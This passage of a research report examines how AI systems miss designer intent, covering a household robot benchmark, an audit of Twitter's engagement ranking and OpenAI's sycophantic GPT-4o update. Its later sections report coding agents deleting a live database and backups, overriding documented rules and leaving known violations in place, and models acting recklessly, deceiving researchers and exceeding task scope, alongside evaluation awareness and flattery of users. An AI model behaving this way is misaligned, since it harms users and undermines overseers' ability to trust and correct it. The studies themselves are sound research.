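5. Once the part works, write down the commands and measurements as a recipe.
6. Attempt the whole task from the beginning and write a procedure for later use.

None of this changed Astra's weights. It kept what it learned in its notes and in the session record, which grew to between 29 and 395 megabytes per task. For the final test, the team froze the session and started every attempt from a fresh copy. Astra could no longer save and restore the scene, check the goal conditions or practise, and it was tested in homes where it had not practised.

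Astra's average Q-score on the 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. On installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 1.0 and the learned policy 0.10. What Astra learned also carried over to some extent to new layouts. When the team moved practice sessions to unfamiliar homes, Astra completed the task on 8 of 17 first attempts, using only its notes.

The team also rebuilt the robot's tools several times in the last ten days, and thinks these changes mattered more than the wording of the prompts. For example, Astra missed objects by centimetres when it estimated positions from flat images, and using the depth camera fixed this.

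### How much the practice results prove

The two averages exaggerate how much better Astra is in general, because the team chose tasks on which the learned policy was weak, which guarantees the policy a low average. The team practised 27 tasks and chose 14 where either Astra had done better in trials or the policy scored about zero, so using Astra risked little. On the other 86 tasks, the policy controlled the robot alone.

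The effect on the contest score was therefore modest. A gain of 0.531 on 14 of 100 tasks would raise the overall average by about 0.07, from 0.392 to about 0.47. The team ran out of time and submitted 106 of Astra's 140 planned attempts, so its official score was 0.446, in ninth place.

Another system's score suggests that careful selection does not fully explain the result. He and colleagues report that SenseNova, another developer, used GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks, with knowledge prepared from the demonstrations. It fully completed 37 per cent of them, compared with 41.2 per cent for the runner-up's trained policies. SenseNova made only one attempt at each task, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

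Both Astra systems were slow and expensive to run. In Larchenko and colleagues' system, a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the time that passed in the simulator, and cost tens of dollars. The simulator paused while Astra was processing, which would not be possible in a real kitchen. Running the learned policy for 1,000 attempts cost about $300, or 30 cents each. SenseNova's system used an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

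A designer's choice depends partly on how often the robot will do the task. Astra needs no finetuning and may be cheaper for a chore that only needs doing once. A trained policy would be better for a household robot that repeats the same chore every day. Larchenko and colleagues suggest combining the two by training a policy on the language model's successful attempts, but did not have time to try this.

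Astra's results also came from more than prompting, since the practice sessions drew on demonstrations, exact goals and automatic feedback after each attempt. Astra may have studied only a few of the 200 demonstrations closely, but the team did not test how well it would do with fewer or none.

### Exact conditions and unstated wishes

BEHAVIOR tests whether an agent can achieve a fully specified goal. A robot that broke a plate while cooking the bacon would still score 1 unless the list of conditions mentioned the plate. A high score is good evidence of ability but weak evidence of how the robot treats wishes the designer left out.

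BASALT comes closer to testing designer intent because its judges can penalise flaws that nobody put into a formula, such as an ugly waterfall or a damaged village. But most of the agents were too weak to test this properly. When neither agent manages to build a pen, a judge learns little about which one better understood what the designer wanted. Judges called 44 per cent of comparisons a draw in both the pen task and the house task.

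An agent that practises might do better on BASALT, but a person or a reward model would have to replace the automatic feedback, for example by judging whether each waterfall picture was scenic. A reward model could judge many more attempts than a person could, but the agent might then learn to get high scores from the model instead of doing what the designer wanted, as the drawer-opening robot did.

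The agent would also have to recognise when it had finished. During the BEHAVIOR tests, Astra sometimes kept acting without making progress because a task looked complete when a condition was still unmet. In a household task, inspecting the scene more closely could in principle reveal the unmet condition. With a waterfall, the agent would need some idea of what view would satisfy the designer.

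## Deployed systems: recommenders, chatbots and coding agents

Nobody can closely judge every output of a service with millions of users, so companies often train the system on what users do anyway, such as replying to a post or pressing a thumbs-up button. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but most users are not thinking about what the system will learn from them.

### A ranking that learned from engagement

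A social media company that wants to show people posts they value can't write that goal down as a reward. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. This is task-specific learning on a large scale, and users supply the data by using the site. The method treats engagement as a sign that someone wants to see a tweet, but people also reply to tweets that infuriate them.

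Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed users with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. As a control, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

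The control matters because some people choose to follow angry accounts. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
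| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so if that was what the company wanted, the algorithm served its intent well. The audit measured how far the ranking departed from what users said they wanted, which shows how far it departed from the company's intent only if the company meant to give users what they said they wanted.

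Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten, which were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. This was almost entirely because the re-ranking removed tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A designer who wants less hostility in general therefore has to add that goal. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, it fell greatly, and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

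The re-ranking was limited to about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit doesn't show lasting harm either. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation.

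### How an update made ChatGPT flattering

A broadly pretrained model can go wrong through a similar signal. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

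OpenAI finetunes a pretrained model on good answers, then trains it by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

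An invented example shows how this can happen without either signal changing. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as the weight w is below one third. At w = 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At w = 0.4, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards flattery.

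OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's written rules discourage sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. The user trial could hardly have revealed the sycophancy, because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had just begun to reward.

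Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

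Neither broad pretraining nor a written statement of the intent prevented this failure. But the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs signal caused it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the signal's effect, OpenAI would need to compare the update with an otherwise identical one that left the signal out.

### Requests that leave something out

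A user who prompts an agent may leave out part of the goal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Users went on to add useful requirements, 52 per cent of which the agent could have inferred from the project itself.

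In the main example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries them. The shop's records show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, it will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. Eight leading models completed between 61 and 83 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt when given the full list of requirements. Their completion rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had only the owner's partial instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1 to 10.9 per cent.

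When the prompt told the models to treat the instruction as evidence, as in inverse reward design, they met more of the requirements on the first attempt than when it told them to take the instruction literally. The difference was 16 to 34 percentage points. Complaints from a simulated owner also helped. After up to four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 29.7 per cent of the tasks, and the best model, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, completed 62.5 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent when given the full list of requirements.

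The agents often fixed the case in the complaint but not the rule behind it. In 25 of 100 audited failures, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it left a violation in place after its own test run showed it. In another 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.

These tasks are harder than ordinary use because their instructions cover at most two of the five requirements, whereas 44 per cent of the real first instructions omitted nothing. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents fail in daily work, but it shows that a model able to meet a requirement may still not look for it.

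### When agents guess

A coding agent's wrong guess can do damage that is hard to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses rely on for software. An agent was reportedly working on a test version of the system, but its instructions did not confine it to that version, and it deleted the company's live database and backups.

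To measure such behaviour, Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 requests for 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release. They varied only the wording, so that some requests named the exact object and others used a phrase like "the old one". They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The agents could act without asking permission.

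The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, and in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted. They almost never refused. The share of runs in which they asked a question ranged from 1.7 per cent with DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness. The rate also depended on the harness, as one OpenAI model asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 10.5 per cent in another.

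Naming the object made the greatest difference. When the request identified it uniquely, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which agents acted were safe and correct, compared with 8.6 per cent when the description was vaguest. The potential for damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread to shared or live systems.

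Most of these models were small or are no longer current. A company can also require a person to approve each action, but this check may be weaker than it sounds. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models with four harnesses on 48 office and programming tasks, in a total of 20,160 runs. They removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may open). A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and obeyed the original constraints.

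| Request | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually left the work unfinished when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as before, but the finished work always broke a constraint and would still look fine to a user who had forgotten to mention it. None of these 2,880 runs succeeded, which suggests that many of the constraints were impossible to guess, so the score mostly reflects missing information rather than poor judgement.

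### What a clarifying question is worth

The last column of the table is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang and colleagues calculated the gain as

gain = average of C × (F − J).

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This optimistically assumes that one question would bring out all the missing information.

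Even so, the gain was only 3.2 points when constraints were missing. No run succeeded in that condition, so J is always 0, and with F at about 0.77, the gain implies that agents asked in only about 4 per cent of runs. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but nothing prompts it to ask about a constraint that nobody has mentioned.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how well coding agents perform when their questions are answered. They based 100 tasks on real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help, and succeeded only if the result passed every test.

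| Model | No questions | Questions answered | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore closed 62 per cent of the gap for one model and 52 per cent for the other. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed 67 per cent of the tasks after asking questions. The models also misunderstood some answers, and later gave incorrect descriptions of between 2.8 and 6.4 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

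The set-up makes questions look more useful than they would be in ordinary work. The researchers told the agents to ask, the client knew every requirement, and another model checked each reply for accuracy. The tests also depended on details that no agent could be expected to guess, such as the exact form of the output, so the scores without questions are unusually low. Questions also can't recover a requirement that the client doesn't know about, such as the shop owner's need to avoid double charges, so the agent has to examine the records to find it.

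### Learning one person's habits

Some unstated wishes reflect personal habit, so a model can't infer them from common sense or a project's files. An assistant asked to prepare an apple has to decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested whether models can infer such preferences from three recordings of a simulated person doing household tasks. The model then received a new, incomplete instruction in another scene and had to name the preference that applied.

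| Model and input | Kind of preference | Correct with three recordings | Correct with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written logs | Where things go and how to handle them | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, written logs | Order of tasks | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Where things go and how to handle them | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Order of tasks | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most of the placement preferences without seeing the person, so many of them are probably habits that most people share. The preferences about order are a better test of personal habits, and the recordings made a very large difference there. The model got the common habits from broad pretraining and learned the person's own habits from a few demonstrations.

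Writing the preference down before planning also helped. Xu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct the model's plan. For placement preferences, where a correct plan averaged 15.8 steps, GPT-5.5 needed 6.1 corrections when it planned directly from the recordings and 2.4 when it first stated the preference in words. It needed only 0.1 when the researchers gave it the preference, so it could plan well once it had the right one. For preferences about order, it needed 9.8 corrections in plans averaging 35.9 steps even with the right preference, so planning remained a problem.

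The person can also read and correct a written preference. In the test, the researchers selected the relevant recordings in advance, but an assistant in someone's home would have to find them among months of unrelated activity. People are also less consistent than a simulation.

### What developers report about agents that overstep

An agent may also exceed a limit that its instructions do state. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results from a new test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. It designed the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

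OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's use of its coding agent. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, which reports the model's safety tests, that evaluation awareness limits what such results reveal. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would at work.

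Anthropic's reports describe less steady progress. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment. It found the later Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, another earlier model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user asked for. In these cases the model understands the goal but ignores limits a reasonable user would expect.

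In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it was withholding the model on safety grounds. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. People had expected it to improve most at working without human help.

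The perfect score of GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month, therefore didn't guarantee that its successor would do as well. The decision also suggests that OpenAI's tests can now stop a launch, as the company promised after the sycophancy episode. But the public accounts mainly describe kinds of conduct, not how often each occurred, so outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was. Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and each defines overstepping differently, so readers can't fairly compare companies using these figures.

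### The missing comparison

None of these cases compares a system trained for one task with a general model doing the same job. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological list. OpenAI compared an update with the previous version, without a control group to isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. The studies of incomplete requests tested only general models. The failure on political tweets therefore isn't evidence against task-specific learning itself. GPT-4o had far broader training than Twitter's algorithm and still went wrong after OpenAI rewarded momentary approval, which suggests that the choice of feedback mattered more than the amount of pretraining.

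Selective reporting also makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate for either approach from the cases companies choose to explain. OpenAI publicly explained the GPT-4o update because it failed in front of millions of people, but companies seldom explain updates that worked or that failed without attracting much attention.

A direct comparison would be feasible for ranking. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same tweets for anger, partisanship and hostility, and its labels led to broadly the same findings as the readers' own. A researcher could also ask each user to describe in a sentence what they want to see, have a general model rank the 20 tweets by that description, and compare its choices with the engagement ranking and the user's own answers. Judging a tweet's tone is easier than judging whether a particular person would value it, so the model might also need a few examples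 of tweets the person had liked.
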